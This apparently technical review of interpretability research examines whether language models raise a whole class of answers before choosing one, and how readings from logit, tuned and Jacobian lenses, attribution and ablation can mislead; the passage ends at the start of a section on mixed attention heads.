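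Searching for labels has two further limits. The lens has one vector per token, so it can't show a label such as "programming language" as a single item. It also doesn't show how the listed words relate. If a readout lists "language", "France" and "French", "language" could be the class of the answer or a general topic.

### Members that rise together

The same study shows most directly that a whole category can rise in the rankings together. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted the list words that the Jacobian lens ranked in the top 25 at any layer in a broad middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read met this criterion, however long the list had become. When the words came from a single category, nearly all 80 met it after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached.

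The count pools words across layers, so it does not show that the whole category was in the readout at any one layer. It includes only the top 25 words at each layer, and for unrelated lists, only one or two of the list's words were in the top 25 at a single layer.

The researchers think the model focuses on the shared category and represents it through the vectors of its members. The unread words support this, since they cannot be memories of earlier items. The researchers also changed the category partway through the list. After eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate the readout. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next.

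A simpler explanation is that each word raises the logits of words associated with it. After "shark" alone, the readout already contained "whale" and "fish", but also the non-animals "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Association could also produce the later concentration on animals. Suppose "shark" raises "whale" and "ocean", while "eagle" raises "sky" and, slightly, "whale". After eight animals, every item has raised the names of other animals a little, but only one or two have raised "ocean". Animal names then have the highest totals, as they might if the model represented the category, although it has only added up associations between pairs of words.

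The abrupt switch to colours counts somewhat against association, because eight animals should outweigh one colour if each word contributes equally. Association could still explain the switch if recent words contribute much more than earlier ones. The unrelated lists suggest that they do, since only the latest few words stayed in the readout. A better test would be a list such as "shark, submarine, harbour, surfboard", whose items share a subject but belong to different classes. If sea-related words filled the readout as fully as animals did, association could explain the original result without a shared category.

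The lists also differ from a factual prompt in how many next words are plausible. After a comma in a list of animals, many animals could come next, so a competent model has to raise the logits of animal words in its final prediction. "People in France speak" has one especially likely answer, "French". The list results therefore don't show that a model raises the logits of language names in general while computing that answer.

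The members of a class can also rise unevenly. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens listed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", most of which are close to the right number. This pattern could give numbers a positive class term, but it may reflect uncertainty about the count rather than a stage at which the model represented "some number".

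### A vector that raises every member equally

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of direction that corresponds to a pure rise of all members of a class. It defines the vector for a category by the effect of adding it to the model's final vector. Adding the vector for "animal" must make an animal word more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird, because otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". It must also leave alone properties that vary independently, such as the language of the output.

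Write $g_v$ for the unembedding vector of word $v$ (after a change of coordinates explained below) and $\ell_C$ for the vector of class $C$. Adding $\alpha\,\ell_C$ multiplies the odds of one member $a$ against another member $b$ by $e^{\alpha\,\ell_C\cdot(g_a-g_b)}$. The odds stay the same for every pair only if all members have the same dot product with $\ell_C$. Park and colleagues prove that, if a perfect class vector exists and the origin is suitably chosen,

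$$\ell_C\cdot g_v=\begin{cases} b_C & \text{if } v \text{ is in } C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } b_C>0$$

Adding $\alpha\,\ell_C$ contributes a class term of $\alpha\, b_C(1-|C|/|V|)$ and a member term of zero. A vector for "country" would be orthogonal to $g_{\text{Italy}}-g_{\text{Spain}}$, the direction that favours Italy over Spain.

The same reasoning applies to classes within classes. The vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". It should also be orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$, so that the mammal vector is the animal vector plus an orthogonal component.

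Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector and then *whiten* the result, rescaling the space until the vocabulary's vectors are equally spread out in every direction. The opposite change to the model's final vector leaves all the probabilities as they were. They then estimate a class vector from its members:

$$\ell_C=(d\cdot\bar g_C)\,d,\qquad d=\frac{\Sigma_C^{+}\,\bar g_C}{\lVert\Sigma_C^{+}\,\bar g_C\rVert}$$

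Here $\bar g_C$ is the average of the members' vectors and $\Sigma_C^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix. The formula gives a direction in which the members score highly and differ little.

The tests used Gemma and LLaMA-3, two families of publicly available models, and more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Conference slides with the same title by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) show that the angles between class vectors in Gemma-2B reflect how close the categories are in WordNet. Another test subtracts a parent category's vector from its child's and measures the cosine between the result and the parent's vector. A cosine of zero means the two are perpendicular. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated this test on Gemma-2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, estimating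 each vector from 70 per cent of its category's words. The cosines were close to zero for true parents and clearly different for randomly assigned ones.

Orthogonality is weaker evidence for a learned class than it seems. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the original code to nonsense categories of unrelated objects and found similar orthogonality. It also found the pattern in random, untrained unembedding vectors. The vectors for joy words were nearly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

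The post attributes these results to whitening and the number of dimensions. Suppose a vocabulary consists of the letters a to f, and whitening has made their six vectors perpendicular and equally long. The average of any three vectors, say those for a, b and c, has the same dot product with each of the three and zero with the others, so an arbitrary set passes the test for a class. Gemma-2B has too many words for all their vectors to be exactly perpendicular, but random directions in its 2,048 dimensions are nearly so, with a cosine between two of them typically about 0.02 in size.

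The comparison with random parents does not remove this problem. If a child and an unrelated parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the test gives a cosine of about −0.71, so it detects that a child's vector overlaps with its real parent's. But that overlap could arise because the child's words are all among the parent's words, which is equally true of a random set and a random subset of it. A stronger test estimates a vector from some members of a class and checks whether it gives similarly high scores to the members left out. A nonsense category should fail, because nothing connects the omitted words with the others.

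Even a perfect result would apply only to the output vocabulary. Park and colleagues set aside the model's internal structure. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out that their method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token words, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. The geometry gives the effect a "country" vector would have if some layer wrote one, but it does not show that any layer writes one on the Colosseum prompt.

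### Why next-word training groups words by category

Training never tells a model that "French" and "German" are both languages, but it does show that both can follow "She speaks fluent". Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context somewhere in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average over the vocabulary gives

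$$\tilde S_{vj}=\begin{cases}1-n_j/|V| & \text{if } v \text{ follows context } j\\ -\,n_j/|V| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of different words that follow context $j$. In an idealised model after very long training, the dominant pattern in the logits closely resembles this table. For a context that 50 languages can follow, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each language has an entry of 0.999 and every other word −0.001. The context then raises all the languages equally, which gives a positive class term and no member terms.

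The table also produces groups at several levels. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a table from sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is" and broke it into its main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They predict that a model learns stronger patterns sooner, assuming that training can place each context's vector freely and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The vectors in real language models have fewer dimensions than that.

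*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports that a transformer trained on an artificial grammar learned word categories in the predicted order, from broad to narrow. The grammar's broad categories divided into narrower ones. The model's word vectors had separated into the broad categories by training step 24,000, the intermediate ones by 69,000 and the narrowest by 134,000. This is the order of learning during training, so a finished model could still compute broad and narrow categories in the same layer.

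Shared contexts cannot be the whole explanation, because most long passages occur only once in training and so have a single next word. Existing theory predicts that, with enough training on such data, a model's final vectors depend only on that word and keep no other similarity between contexts. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with 800 inputs that combined two colours and four shapes. An input containing a dark red and a small circle had the label "red circle", and the eight labels did not indicate that "red circle" and "red square" shared a colour.

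Early in training, the models nevertheless represented inputs with a shared colour or shape as similar. This similarity later weakened, especially in larger models, and the vectors moved towards the arrangement that the theory predicts. The last layer moved furthest, while earlier and intermediate layers could still show the shared attributes. Class structure in the middle of a network may therefore be a lasting result of how the model learned, whether or not later layers use it to select an answer.

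Nava and Wyart show that category structure can also arise from how often words appear near each other. Co-occurrence declines roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet. Their example is a small tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. On their fitted curve, the co-occurrence value is 1.97 for a word paired with itself, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree". Among "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the pattern shared by all four words has a strength of 2.16, the contrast between plants and animals 2.11, and the contrast between "bird" and "fish" 1.80. The contrast between plants and animals is stronger than the one between "bird" and "fish" because it draws on the similarity within each branch.

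The same ordering appeared across many WordNet categories, both in simple word vectors computed from co-occurrence and in Gemma 2B's unembedding. Vectors constructed from the fitted curve alone also came close to the orthogonality that Park and colleagues predicted. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry need not come from a mechanism for handling categories, though a model may still use it. The unembedding vectors of language names therefore tend to overlap before the model has read any prompt, so a component that writes only "French" into the residual stream can also slightly raise the logit for "German".

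## How readings of class-wide logits can mislead

Because the unembedding vectors of language names point in similar directions, a component can raise the logits of many languages while writing only one language's vector. Suppose every unembedding vector has length 1, and the vector for "French" has a dot product of 0.6 with the vectors for "German" and "Spanish", and 0.1 with the vector for "table". On the prompt "People in France speak", an attention head writes 4 times the French vector and nothing else. Leaving out normalisation, this adds 4 to the logit of "French", 2.4 each to "German" and "Spanish", and 0.4 to "table", so each wrong language gains six times as much as "table".

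### One answer can look like a whole class

If "table" is a typical word, the average logit in the vocabulary rises by about 0.4, and the average for the three languages rises by 2.93. The head therefore has a class term of 2.53 and a member term for "French" of 1.07. Going by these numbers, it mainly raises the logits of languages in general and adds a little extra for French.

A second head could have the same class term by favouring all three languages equally. If it writes 1.33 times each language's vector, and "German" and "Spanish" also have a dot product of 0.6 with each other, each language gains 1.33 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 2.93, and "table" again gains 0.4. Researchers can tell the heads apart by changing the subject of the prompt and checking whether the member terms change with it.

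| Head | Subject | Class term | Member term, French | Member term, German | Member term, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the answer | France | 2.53 | 1.07 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Writes only the answer | Germany | 2.53 | −0.53 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| Writes all three languages | France | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes all three languages | Germany | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class term is the same in every row, so its persistence when the subject changes is not evidence of a class signal. The member terms distinguish the heads, because only the first head switches from favoring French to favoring German.

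The confound is harder to see in a larger class. If a class has $n$ members whose vectors have a dot product of $r$ with each other and $t$ with a typical word, a head that writes $k$ times the vector for one member has

$$\text{class term} = k\left(\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n} - t\right), \qquad \text{member term of that word} = k(1-r)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 50 languages and the other numbers unchanged, the class term is 2.03 and the member term for "French" is 1.57. The other 49 languages each have a member term of −0.03, so they seem to rise by almost the same amount. If the languages overlap by only 0.2, the class term falls to 0.46 and the member term for "French" rises to 3.14. Researchers can calculate the real overlaps from the unembedding matrix before running any prompt, to find how large a class term to expect from a component that writes only the answer.

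A real head may write both the answer and a signal for the class. Its member terms would then change with the subject, even though the class still plays a part. One way to look for the class signal is to subtract the part of the head's output that lies along the French vector and recalculate the other logits. This leaves nothing of the first head's output, but the second head still adds 1.17 to "German" and 0.11 to "table". The test is strict because the subtraction also removes much of any class signal.

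The relation in the prompt needs to vary too. A head that raises the logits of languages on every text, including recipes, would pass the test with different subjects. If its class term for languages is a response to a request for a language, the term should drop when the request is for the capital of France instead.

### Later layers can erase what a component wrote

Direct attribution treats a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe a head for which this is false. They studied GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers, and tracked how much of each component's output remained at later points. For an output $b$ and a later residual vector $x$, they calculated

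$$\frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is about 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the value stayed near 1 through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled a median of 91 per cent of the earlier head's output.

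The researchers checked that these six heads were responding to the earlier one by removing its output from the information the six could copy. The value then stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancellation depended on the six heads reading that output.

The researchers next looked for words whose unembedding vectors aligned with the first-layer head's output, and wrote prompts for which those words were the right answer. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model preferred "bottom" to "top", and attribution analysis attributed a substantial part of that preference to the head. But when they fed the head text from 300 unrelated samples, its measured contribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts. The first-layer head evidently produced much the same output whatever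 the text, and later heads removed most of it.

The researchers chose these prompts to expose the problem, so the prompts don't show how common it is. On 30 random samples, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61 per cent of the head's apparent contribution. These results all concern one head in one small model.

Suppose a head in layer 3 has a class term of 2 for languages, and heads in layer 10 have a combined class term of −1.8 because they erase its output. The total of 0.2 is correct, but a ranking of components would place the first head among the main components that promote languages and the later heads among the main ones that suppress them, even though the later heads only remove the earlier signal. Layers 4 to 9 could have used that signal before it was erased, so a small class term in the final logits does not rule out a class representation that was useful earlier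 in the model.

Partial reversal also seems common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If two outputs have equal magnitude, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

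The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, which indicates that the next layer responds to that output and doesn't just happen to push in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's estimated response to small changes along the strongest directions in a layer's output tended either to cancel the change almost completely or to amplify it by about half.

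They suggest that one layer promotes several candidates and the next suppresses those that don't fit. In their example, the model is reading "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to suppress all but "million". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a lens applied between the two layers would show several members of a class raised together, and after the second layer only the correct one would stay raised. This would look exactly like a class-first computation, even though the raised set might contain only a few candidates and last for a single layer.

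The reversal did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so findings about how long a class signal persists in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models. In the five families that show the reversal, it is safer to interpret one layer's class term together with the next layer's.

### Later layers can compensate for a removed component

Ablation seems to avoid these problems because it lets every later layer respond. It also captures effects that attribution misses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing early layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model greatly changed its output, although those layers had almost no direct effect on the logits. Any attribution of class terms would have ranked these layers as unimportant.

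For later layers, the comparison gave the opposite result. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer, they measured the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

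Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so removing a middle layer that contributed 2 to a logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

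An ablation can therefore have no effect for two different reasons. In *erasure*, a later component always cancels the signal, so it never reaches the output directly. In *self-repair*, the signal reaches the output, but another component supplies it when the first one is missing. If removing a head with a large class term for countries leaves the answer unchanged, researchers can look for the cause by comparing the class terms of later components before and after the removal. A negative term that shrinks towards zero points to erasure, while a positive term that grows points to self-repair.

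McGrath and colleagues tracked only the top answer, so they could not tell whether the later layers restored the logit for "baseball" alone or the logits for all sports. A test for a class signal would also need to take the replacement output from a question that calls for a different kind of answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Later components sometimes restored little of the correct word's logit and sometimes raised it above its value before the removal. A fixed correction, such as assuming 70 per cent repair, would therefore not make an individual ablation result reliable.

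Part of the repair did not come from other heads or MLP layers at all. Removing a head often reduces the $\sigma$ of the final normalisation to a smaller $\sigma'$, which scales up everything that remains. If $z$ is a word's original logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average, and $\Delta s$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta s$$

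For example, suppose $z$ is 15, the removal takes away 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the removal subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no component has changed its output in response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

The same factor applies to class terms. If the final logits for languages average 10 above the vocabulary mean, a 2 per cent increase adds 0.2 to that gap. This would hide most of the effect of removing a head with a class term of 0.3. Holding $\sigma$ at its original value during the ablation prevents this.

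### Lenses read some layers badly

The logit lens applies the final layer's coordinates to every layer. To test how well this works, Belrose and colleagues compared the directions in which Pythia 12B's internal states varied most at each layer. These directions drifted steadily with depth and often changed sharply at the last layer. A language signal in an early layer might therefore point in a direction that the final unembedding matrix associates with unrelated words, so a low class term there does not show that the class is absent.

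The logit lens can also give a word a high probability for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary word over a large amount of text, then did the same for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the averages of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by 0.0068 bits. If the lens overstates language names at layer 10 on all texts, a high class term there is weak evidence about how the model processes "People in France speak". Subtracting the average class term on unrelated texts at the same layer would correct for this.

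In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input word in more than half of the layers, which is easy to mistake for a class label. At the word "country" in the Colosseum prompt, for example, a lens that only returned its input would give "country" at layer after layer. Reading at the final "of" avoids this repetition of the input, although an attention head could still have copied "country" to that position.

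Whether a class label seems to come before the answer depends on the lens. The tuned lens corrects for the changing coordinates, but it is trained to match the final output, so it can hide earlier steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken step is Mars. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 per cent.

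The researchers think that the tuned lens predicts from early layers what kind of word the answer will be, then outputs the likeliest word of that kind. If they are right, the lens is a poor tool for finding "Mars", but the kind of answer can be recovered early. They did not test this explanation across a whole class. They also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its learned offset. This offset is the same for every prompt, so a high class term in those layers could be a fixed bias of the lens.

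The Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. Its developers do not know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the lens misreads. They found that the lens's word vectors occupy relatively few dimensions there. This should make the similar-vector problem worse, because the vectors are more likely to overlap, and a signal for one word will then raise the scores of many others.

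In later layers, there is better evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions that affect the model's output. On prompts that require an unspoken step, deleting the lens's vector for that step changed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. This supports using the Jacobian lens's vectors in interventions.

### What the failed replication on GPT-2 tested

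In the forum post about the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at every layer of GPT-2 small, on 60 prompts that the author had not used to fit the Jacobian lens. On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens won at 22 of 23 layers. The author counts the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, which had a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens, but calls the margin a rounding error.

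The author, a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, checked the implementation. Replacing the Jacobian matrix with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. The original fit used only 30 sequences, compared with 1,000 for the published lens, but refitting on 150 sequences made little difference.

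The test measured how well each lens recovered the model's next word, and the Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at this on Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-2 experiments did not test its intended use, finding unspoken intermediate steps, so their result is consistent with the developers' own. The result is a reason not to use the lens to estimate the next-word logits of class members, but it leaves open whether the lens can find a label such as "language" in GPT-2.

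A second test in the post is somewhat stronger evidence against the lens. The lens averages effects over later positions, so it might be expected to do well on words soon after the next one. On GPT-2 small, it also did worse than the logit lens on each of the next five words. But these were just the words that followed in the text, and a model need not represent any of them five words ahead. A better test would use questions that have a known intermediate step and that the model has been shown to answer correctly.

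The logit lens is also especially hard to beat on GPT-2, since Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well there but poorly on several other models. The developers ran their comparisons on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose weights are not public. The developers have released their code and test prompts, so others can run the same comparison on larger open models.

The post's warning about word frequency is more useful. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, the constant that the final layer adds to each word's logit had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A lens that includes this constant therefore favours common words regardless of the prompt. One variant set all but the largest 1 per cent of the lens's entries to zero, and the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. However, it produced only nine different top words across all 60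 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A class of common words, such as sports, could likewise outscore a class of rare ones on frequency alone. Removing the constant, or choosing control words of similar frequency, reduces the risk.

### Readers choose the words and the class

A lens returns a ranked list of words for every layer, and the reader must decide which words count as evidence of a class. Suppose a reader inspects the top 10 words at 25 layers and accepts "speech", "tongue", "English" or anything similar as a sign of the class "language". If each entry independently had a 1 per cent chance of being such a word, the reader would find at least one in 92 per cent of cases. Neighbouring layers often share words, so the true figure would be lower, but the search still offers many chances for an accidental match. The Jacobian lens also produces some lists that its developers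 say they cannot interpret, and they have not measured how common these are.

Lincroft and colleagues saw how readily people find patterns when they taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students. Of the ten who finished the exercise, nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on prompts they had written. One gave the model "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in intermediate layers before the final prediction, "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. A first step would be to choose the words and layers in advance and count how often the same words appear on control prompts.

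Class terms avoid the search through lists, but they depend on which words the researcher puts in the class. "French", "German" and "Spanish" name nationalities as well as languages. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of every nationality adjective and nothing to other words. If 40 of the 50 words on a list of languages are also nationality adjectives, the average logit on the list rises by 2.4, even though the component doesn't respond to whether a word names a language. Comparing "Hindi" and "Swahili" with "Mexican" and "Canadian" would reveal the mistake, because the component raises only the logits of the second pair.

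An average can also hide a single large value. A component that adds 50 to "French" and nothing to the other 49 languages raises the class average by 1, as does a component that adds 1 to each of the 50. Reporting the median as well distinguishes these cases, but overlapping vectors can raise the median too.

Names that take several tokens are also a problem. The token "New" begins both "New Zealand" and "New York" and is an ordinary adjective, so a rise in its logit does not show that the model favours a country. Leaving such names out gives cleaner scores but limits the class to countries with short or common names. The developers of the Jacobian lens have experimented with vectors for longer words, built from the model's average state just before each word would appear. They caution that this method shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

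### Which intervention would settle each reading

Several of these ambiguities disappear if researchers patch between prompts that differ in both subject and relation. For example, they can take a vector from "The capital of Japan is" and insert it at the end of "People in France speak". If the model then outputs "Tokyo", the vector carried a particular answer. If it outputs "Paris", the vector changed the kind of answer, while the subject still came from the second prompt.

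| Reading | What it supports | What it leaves open | Intervention that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component has a positive class term | Its output favours class members over the average word | It may write one member whose vector overlaps with the others, or later layers may erase its output | Patch its output from a prompt with a different subject and relation, and see whether the answer changes in kind or to the other prompt's answer |
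| Class members score highly in the logit lens at a middle layer | Read in the final layer's coordinates, the state favours the class | The lens may favour those words on any text, and the next layer may reverse the signal | Remove the direction shared by the members at that layer, and see whether words outside the class gain probability |
| A class label tops the Jacobian lens | The state tends to make the model say that word now or later | The label may be a copy, a topic or the name of an operation | Swap the vector for "language" with the one for "capital", and see whether "French" changes to "Paris" |
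| A tuned lens or probe detects the class | The class is recoverable from the state | The model may not use the information, or may not yet have raised any member | Remove the detected direction, and compare the effect with removing an unrelated direction of the same strength |
| Removing a component has no effect | The model can produce the answer without it | Later layers may erase its signal, replace it or rescale the remaining logits | Repeat the removal with the normalisation fixed, then also remove the later components whose class terms grew |
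| A patch changes the kind of answer but keeps the subject | The patched vector is sufficient to change what the model retrieves | It may carry an operation, such as "give the capital", instead of a class | Patch between two relations with the same class, such as "capital" and "largest city", and see whether the answer still changes |

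## Attention heads and MLP layers that raise a whole class of answers

The main evidence that some components raise a whole answer class comes from Chughtai and colleagues. They studied Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. For each component, they measured how much it raised the correct answer, other words connected with the subject, and other possible answers for the relation.

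The model's final ranking reflects both the subject and the relation. After "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country, as the relation requires, but the Colosseum isn't there. Rome is connected with the Colosseum but isn't a country.

### Sorting heads by the source of their contribution

The researchers wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, including "plays the sport of", "has the capital city of" and "is a professor at the university of". They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-ranked words, and it usually ranked first. GPT-4 listed words related to each subject and words that could answer each relation, and the researchers edited the lists by hand. For the Sydney Opera House, the subject list includes "Sydney", "1973" and "performing arts", and the relation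 list contains more than 50 countries.

They then calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer, split it by source position, and averaged it over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a *subject head* if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, a *relation head* if the reverse was true, and a *mixed head* otherwise. For example, a head that gets 0.8 from the relation and 0.05 from the subject is a relation head, but it would be mixed if it got 0.1 from the subject. The researchers describe the boundary as somewhat arbitrary. They classified heads separately for each relation, so the same head can be a subject head for countries and a mixed head for sports.

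The rule uses only the correct answer, so it doesn't show whether a head also raises the rest of the class. To check this, the researchers compared the head's contribution to the correct answer with its average contribution to the five other class members it affected most. That average can overstate how much the head raises the class as a whole. A head that added 2 to the logits of five countries and nothing to those of 55 others would average 2 on this measure, but only 0.17 over all 60. The longer lists of words that each head promotes better show how much of the class it raises.

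### Subject heads

Subject heads attend strongly from the final position to the subject and write attributes of it. The researchers could therefore examine a head without asking a question, by applying the head's fixed matrix and then the unembedding to the subject's vector. Head 9 in layer 21 (L21H9) gives "basketball" and "shooting" for Michael Jordan, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. L17H2 gives "USA" for Michael Jordan and "India" for the Taj Mahal. L17H17, which also extracts countries, gives "Jordan" for Michael Jordan, presumably because of his surname.

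These heads have large member terms that switch when the subject changes. Their class terms may also be positive, because the vectors of related words overlap, but a head that raises "basketball" for one athlete and "tennis" for another is not encoding "some sport".

Many subject heads also write their attribute when the prompt calls for a different one. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" significantly. L22H17, which extracts basketball and no other sport, attends to basketball players' names about equally strongly whatever the relation. Any sports words that rank high in the logit lens on this prompt therefore come from Jordan's name alone, and they don't show that the model was predicting a sport as the answer.

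A few heads change their attention depending on the relation. For example, L17H2 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. The researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant for the facts they studied.

An entire attention layer can produce class-like output in the same way. The forum post *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, which also follows "The capital of Germany is" through the layers, applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output. Layer 24 consistently favoured words related to countries. For "My favorite dish to eat is", the top words named cuisines such as Asian and Italian. "Ramen generally consists of" produced words related to Japan, and "Pineapples are a delicious fruit" produced Hawaii. None of these prompts requires a country as the answer. On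 the favourite dish prompt, later layers replaced the country information with more generic answers.

The layer's output varied with the prompt, with ramen leading to Japan and pineapples to Hawaii. This suggests that the layer supplies places associated with whatever the text mentions, so a positive class term for countries would be weak evidence that the layer responds to the question. The post shows a few prompts and gives no count of how often the pattern occurs.

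### Relation heads

Relation heads attend to the words that express the relation, and they raise the logits of many possible answers regardless of which one is correct. On prompts about capitals, their contributions to a range of cities hardly changed when the researchers changed the country. Each head raised some cities more than others, but these were mostly the same cities from prompt to prompt. Such a head has a positive class term and member terms that barely change with the subject, as expected of a head that writes a signal for the class.

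The researchers also tested whether these heads pass on information about the subject through later components. They inserted the outputs of the top five relation heads from one prompt into another prompt with the same relation but a different subject. On sports prompts, this did not reduce performance on average. On country prompts, the average log-probability of the correct answer did not fall either, although its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. The relation heads in this model therefore carry little subject-specific information.

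Because both prompts in each pair had the same relation, the experiment could not show whether the heads determine the kind of answer. Inserting the heads' outputs from a capital-city prompt into a country prompt would test this.

The words that relation heads promote most are often labels rather than answers. The table gives examples from the most important relation head for each prompt.

| Prompt | Words at or near the top | Class members and their ranks |
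|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan plays the sport of | games, roles, genres | soccer 6th, tennis 9th, basketball 31st |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | territory, countries, country | England 5th, Netherlands 9th, France 11th |
| England has the capital city of | city, cities, metropolitan | London 8th, Paris 25th, Delhi 31st |

All ten relations in the study name the answer class, as in "the country of" or "the university of". A relation head might therefore do little more than copy the word "country", which would also raise "England" and "France" because their vectors overlap with the vector for "country". The copying can't be entirely literal, because "games" ranks above "sport" for the first prompt in the table and "territory" above "country" for the second. Prompts that call for a class without naming it, such as "People in France speak", would be a stronger test.

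The categories are also broader than the answer classes. The top 50 words for the sports head include "violin" and "biology", and the researchers note that it extracts other things that a person can play. Across 10,000 other factual prompts, the words that L13H31, a relation head for both sports and countries, promoted most strongly included "locations", "places", "cities" and "languages". A class term for countries in this head is therefore better evidence for "something to do with places" than for "some country".

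The separation between class and subject was weaker in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, where L26H6 attended only to the relation but raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports regardless of the player. Information about the player had evidently reached the word "sport" before the head read from it. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms, so the clearer separation in the smaller model may be partly due to its size.

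### Mixed heads

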